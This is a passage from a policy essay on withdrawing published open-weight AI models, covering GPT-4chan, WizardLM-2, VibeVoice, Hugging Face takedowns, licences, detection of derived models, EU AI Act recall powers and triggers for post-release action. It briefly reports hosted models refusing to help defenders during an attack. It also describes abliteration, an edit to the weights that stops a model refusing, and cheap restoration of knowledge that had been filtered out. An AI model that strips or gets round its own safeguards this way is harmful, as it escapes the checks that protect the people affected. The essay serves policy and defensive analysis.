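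| VibeVoice, 2025 | Microsoft, after it found people using the model in ways it had not intended | Ten days | In a volunteer-run version and on Hugging Face |

The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher made GPT-4chan by training an open model on posts from 4chan's politics board. Hugging Face first disabled the tool that let visitors try the model on its page. Its chief executive wrote in *Decision to Post*, a discussion on that page, that the company had decided to keep the weights available, partly because researchers could learn from them. Users objected that anyone could still download the model and automate harassment, and one noted that people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times. Hugging Face then hurriedly added a feature that required users to request access, and soon blocked downloads altogether.

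Staff gave their reasons in *Conditions for availability*, a discussion Kilcher started. They could not find a licence or access check that would limit the model to research. They also wrote that Kilcher had contacted them a few weeks before the release, and that they should have asked him to delay it. A delay would have worked much better than the block, because by the time staff blocked the model, other people had put the weights on the Internet Archive. The block also didn't stop anyone from repeating the work, and in 2025 another user published *GPT4chan-8B* on Hugging Face itself.

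WizardLM-2 is a different case because Microsoft deleted it over a missed safety test, and nobody had found the model dangerous. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve models before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, and the team said it had "accidentally missed" the test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people downloaded the model in the few hours it was available and uploaded it again. Users were soon running compressed copies, as they described in *winner winner chicken dinner*, a discussion on Hugging Face.

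VibeVoice turns text into speech and can imitate a voice from a recording. Microsoft published it on 25 August 2025. On 4 September it took down the code and the larger of two models, and volunteers made a backup the same day, according to vibevoice-community (2025). The next day Microsoft posted a notice about misuse but didn't describe the misuse or give the number of cases, so outsiders can't judge whether the removal was proportionate.

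In its original notice, which survives in a copy of *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft promised to keep the project disabled "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No developer could meet that condition for a voice model, and the current notice omits it. The withdrawal was also incomplete, since Microsoft's page for the smaller model, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, and another user's copy of the larger one were both still up in August 2026.

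Microsoft had more success restricting a later version. In December 2025 it published a faster VibeVoice model with a fixed set of voices, to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and asked users who wanted other voices to contact its staff. According to vibevoice-community, this model cannot clone voices. The restriction does not affect the August models, but Microsoft could impose it without retrieving anything it had already published.

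### Can a fast removal work?

Large files give a developer a little time to remove them before downloads finish. The 1.2 terabytes of Inkling 2 Small would take 27 hours to download over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, so removing the files within a few hours would interrupt most such downloads. But a data centre with a connection 100 times as fast would need only 16 minutes, and one complete copy is enough to share the model with everyone else.

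The number of copies also grows quickly. At gpt-oss-120b's download rate of roughly 4,000 an hour, a model would have been downloaded about 20,000 times if it were removed after five hours, and about a million times if it were removed after ten days. Many of these downloads are probably automated repeats, but if one in a thousand of the first 20,000 led to someone keeping a copy to share, there would be 20 other sources for the weights.

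Removals can also make people more determined to keep copies. In the GPT-4chan discussion, the company Cynthia Systems wrote that it would make extra backups of models that others might consider inappropriate. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises a file-sharing archive for open models, designed so that no single owner can take them down.

### What hosting sites removed in 2026

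In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. It works because a small part of a model's internal activity can determine whether it refuses.

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the same uploader still offered an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 and another abliterated GLM-5.3, the latter available to anyone who accepted its conditions. Another user offered a version of GLM-5.3 described as built for offensive hacking. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

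Hugging Face's content policy bans material designed to damage or break into systems, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The ban covers a model marketed for attacks, but it is less clear whether it covers one that merely never refuses. Such models are common. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). If the site removes models based on their names, uploaders can choose less conspicuous ones.

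In 2025, the site Civitai banned models that imitate real people. People then moved them to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", and a separate website helped users find them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Researchers at the University of Zurich had a list of the banned files with each one's hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Hugging Face could use such a list to block exact copies, but changing a single number in the weights produces a different hash.

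Hosting sites have more control over tools that run on their own computers. In July 2026, the nonprofit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face and found that seven would undress a woman in response to a plain request. According to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026), only 3% of the tools AI Forensics examined had any moderation. Hugging Face could switch those tools off for everyone at once.

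Private companies may also apply their rules unevenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that Hugging Face had removed models that imitated the Chinese president but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. Such differences would be easier to challenge if a site published its reason for each removal and allowed appeals.

### Licences, warnings and detection

| Measure | Whom it can stop | Whom it doesn't stop |
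|---|---|---|
| Deleting the weights from major sites | People who would use only an easy or official download | Anyone who has a copy or can find one |
| Asking commercial hosts to stop running the model or add filters | People without suitable hardware | People who install it on owned or rented machines |
| Changing or enforcing the licence | Companies that a developer can identify and sue | Criminals and anonymous users |
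| Warning defenders | Attackers whose targets act on the warning | Attackers whose targets don't |
| Detecting derived models | People who upload them to cooperating sites | People who share them privately |
| Ending updates | Users who need support and fixes | Anyone satisfied with the current version |

A new licence usually applies only to new versions. *Introducing WizardLM-2* announced that Microsoft's WizardLM team had released two of its models under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence gives permanent permission to use and share the files, so Microsoft could delete its own copies, but others had the right to keep theirs. Meta's stricter Llama licences let Meta end the agreement with a user who breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model. Meta can enforce this against a company it can find, but would struggle to prove what an anonymous person runs at home.

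Usage restrictions are harder to enforce when a model's licence and a separate policy set different terms. Thinking Machines labels Inkling as an Apache 2.0 model, but its separate usage policy also covers the weights and modified versions. A user pointed out on the model's page that the label could mislead people about what they may do. A developer that hopes to enforce its usage policy should put the restrictions in the licence before the first download.

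Warnings to defenders are more useful because they don't depend on the attacker's cooperation. If a voice model can imitate bank customers, the developer can alert banks, which can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. Microsoft also put an inaudible watermark in VibeVoice's audio, which could help investigators identify recordings made with the model, unless users have found a way to remove the watermark.

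Researchers are developing better ways to find modified models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes a program that maps which models and datasets on Hugging Face derive from one another. It starts with a few models known to be uncensored and predicts which related ones are too. Uploaders can evade it by not saying which model theirs came from. Casper and colleagues describe tests that compare two models' weights to determine whether the models share an origin. These tests don't require honest labels, but they do require the suspect model's files, so they can't find a model on a criminal's own computer.

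Ending updates has little effect if volunteers can take over. After Microsoft stopped supporting the original VibeVoice, vibevoice-community kept the code working and added fine-tuning tools that Microsoft's release had lacked. Volunteers would find it much harder to train a successor to a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so withholding the next version matters more for the most capable models.

### When can the European Commission recall a model?

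On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can inspect a model, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would normally gather information and evaluate the model first. It may also talk to the developer and accept binding commitments instead. It can ask for safety measures only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU. The article sets no separate test for a recall, which leaves the Commission considerable discretion. Although the Act calls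 this a request, a developer can be fined for ignoring it.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission could still require a developer that has published weights to delete its own download pages, stop offering a hosted version and notify other hosts. The Act defines a recall for AI systems as getting them back, taking them out of service or disabling them, and a developer can do none of these to copies other people have downloaded. A recall of open weights would therefore amount to a withdrawal from official sources, and a developer could comply fully while people kept using the model.

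The power also doesn't cover most people who alter models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Abliteration uses a tiny fraction of that, so the Commission would have to rely on other laws to act against the uploader or the hosting site. France's children's commissioner tried that route after the AI Forensics report by referring Hugging Face to the Commission, the French police's reporting service and the media regulator (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

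The Commission had not publicly ordered a recall by early December 2026. On 11 September, its spokesman mentioned its power to do so when journalists asked about incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents. This was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the incidents the first test of the rules, but they involved closed developers, so nobody yet knows how the Commission would handle open weights. Its capacity is also limited. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

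No American law appears to give officials a comparable power over published weights. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on safety plans, incident reports and penalties. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. The governor vetoed it.

The closest federal example is the Federal Trade Commission's power to make a company delete a model as part of a settlement. In 2021 it required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Such an order binds the company, so it would not apply to people who had already downloaded a model. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend services offered to the public, but this power over hosting doesn't extend to private copies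 either.

### Does removal harm only lawful users?

Critics argue, with good reason, that when weights are taken down, criminals will find another copy while businesses and researchers comply. A company's lawyers may forbid staff to use a file from an anonymous uploader, who could have tampered with it, but a fraudster doesn't need legal approval to use it.

Removal can also hurt defenders. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2 in the July attack after hosted models refused to help. If Z.AI had deleted GLM-5.2 a few weeks earlier because attackers could use it, staff without a saved copy could not have used it.

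Removing a published model may still reduce misuse, because many people who misuse models are not determined criminals. Someone who wants to make a fake nude image of a classmate may use the first tool that works and give up if finding another takes an afternoon. Nobody seems to have measured how much misuse falls after a removal.

Whether deleting a model is worthwhile depends on what the model is mostly for. Suppose that deletion makes 80% of new harmless users and 50% of new misusers give up. If a general model attracts 10,000 harmless users and 100 misusers a month, deleting it stops 50 misusers but also turns away 8,000 harmless users. That is worthwhile only if one misuser does more harm than 160 harmless users do good. If a tool for undressing people attracts 100 harmless users and 1,000 misusers, deleting it stops 500 misusers and turns away 80 harmless users, which is easy to justify.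 These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the case for removing models built for abuse is stronger than the case for removing general ones.

A developer that withdraws a general model can limit the disruption by offering lawful users a corrected version at the same time. It can also give researchers controlled access to the old version so they can repeat earlier experiments. Hugging Face rejected controlled access for GPT-4chan because it could not guarantee that people would use the model only for research. That standard was too strict, since determined misusers could already get the weights elsewhere.

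### Triggers for action after release

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* recommends 15 measures, including policies for withdrawing models and responding to incidents. A developer should write these policies before publication, while it still has time to agree with the main hosting sites on whom to contact and how quickly the sites will act.

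| Trigger | Response that can still work | Condition for resuming releases |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators confirm serious misuse | Warn likely targets, ask hosts to block that use, and remove variants built for it | Tests show that the next version doesn't help with the same misuse, or defenders have closed the route |
| Testers find a dangerous new ability in the published model | Tell defenders privately before publishing the method, ask hosts to add filters, and hold back later versions | The next version stays below the trigger when tested with the same method |
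| A safeguard that justified the release fails | Publish the failure, reassess the model as if it had no such safeguard, and stop releases that rely on it | A new safeguard survives the same attack, or the model is safe without one |

To confirm misuse, the developer would need evidence from a hosting company, the police or a victim's computers. An online rumour should be enough to start an investigation and contact hosts, but not to delete a model. Because this trigger requires evidence of harm, it suits fraud and harassment better than biological weapons.

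If testers find a new ability in a released model, announcing it publicly could alert attackers. Suppose new agent software lets a two-month-old open model break into a common type of server. The developer should tell the server's makers first and give them a deadline to fix the flaw before it is made public, as security researchers do. It should also ask commercial hosts to watch for the attack. Deleting the weights immediately might draw attention to the flaw before it is fixed.

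A safeguard failure is usually the easiest trigger to confirm, because another laboratory can repeat the attack. Suppose a developer published a model because filtering its training data was supposed to keep out knowledge of virology. If somebody restores that knowledge for a few hundred dollars, the original reason for publication no longer holds. Replacing the file would protect people who download the model later, but it would not affect anyone who had kept the old version. The developer should therefore also warn DNA suppliers and health authorities if the restored knowledge is dangerous.

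The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* recommends extending safety obligations to companies that host models for others. A law could require hosts to act within a day once a regulator confirms one of these triggers, and to keep evidence of serious misuse. The developer could contact the largest hosts the same day, but only a regulator could force unwilling hosts to act.
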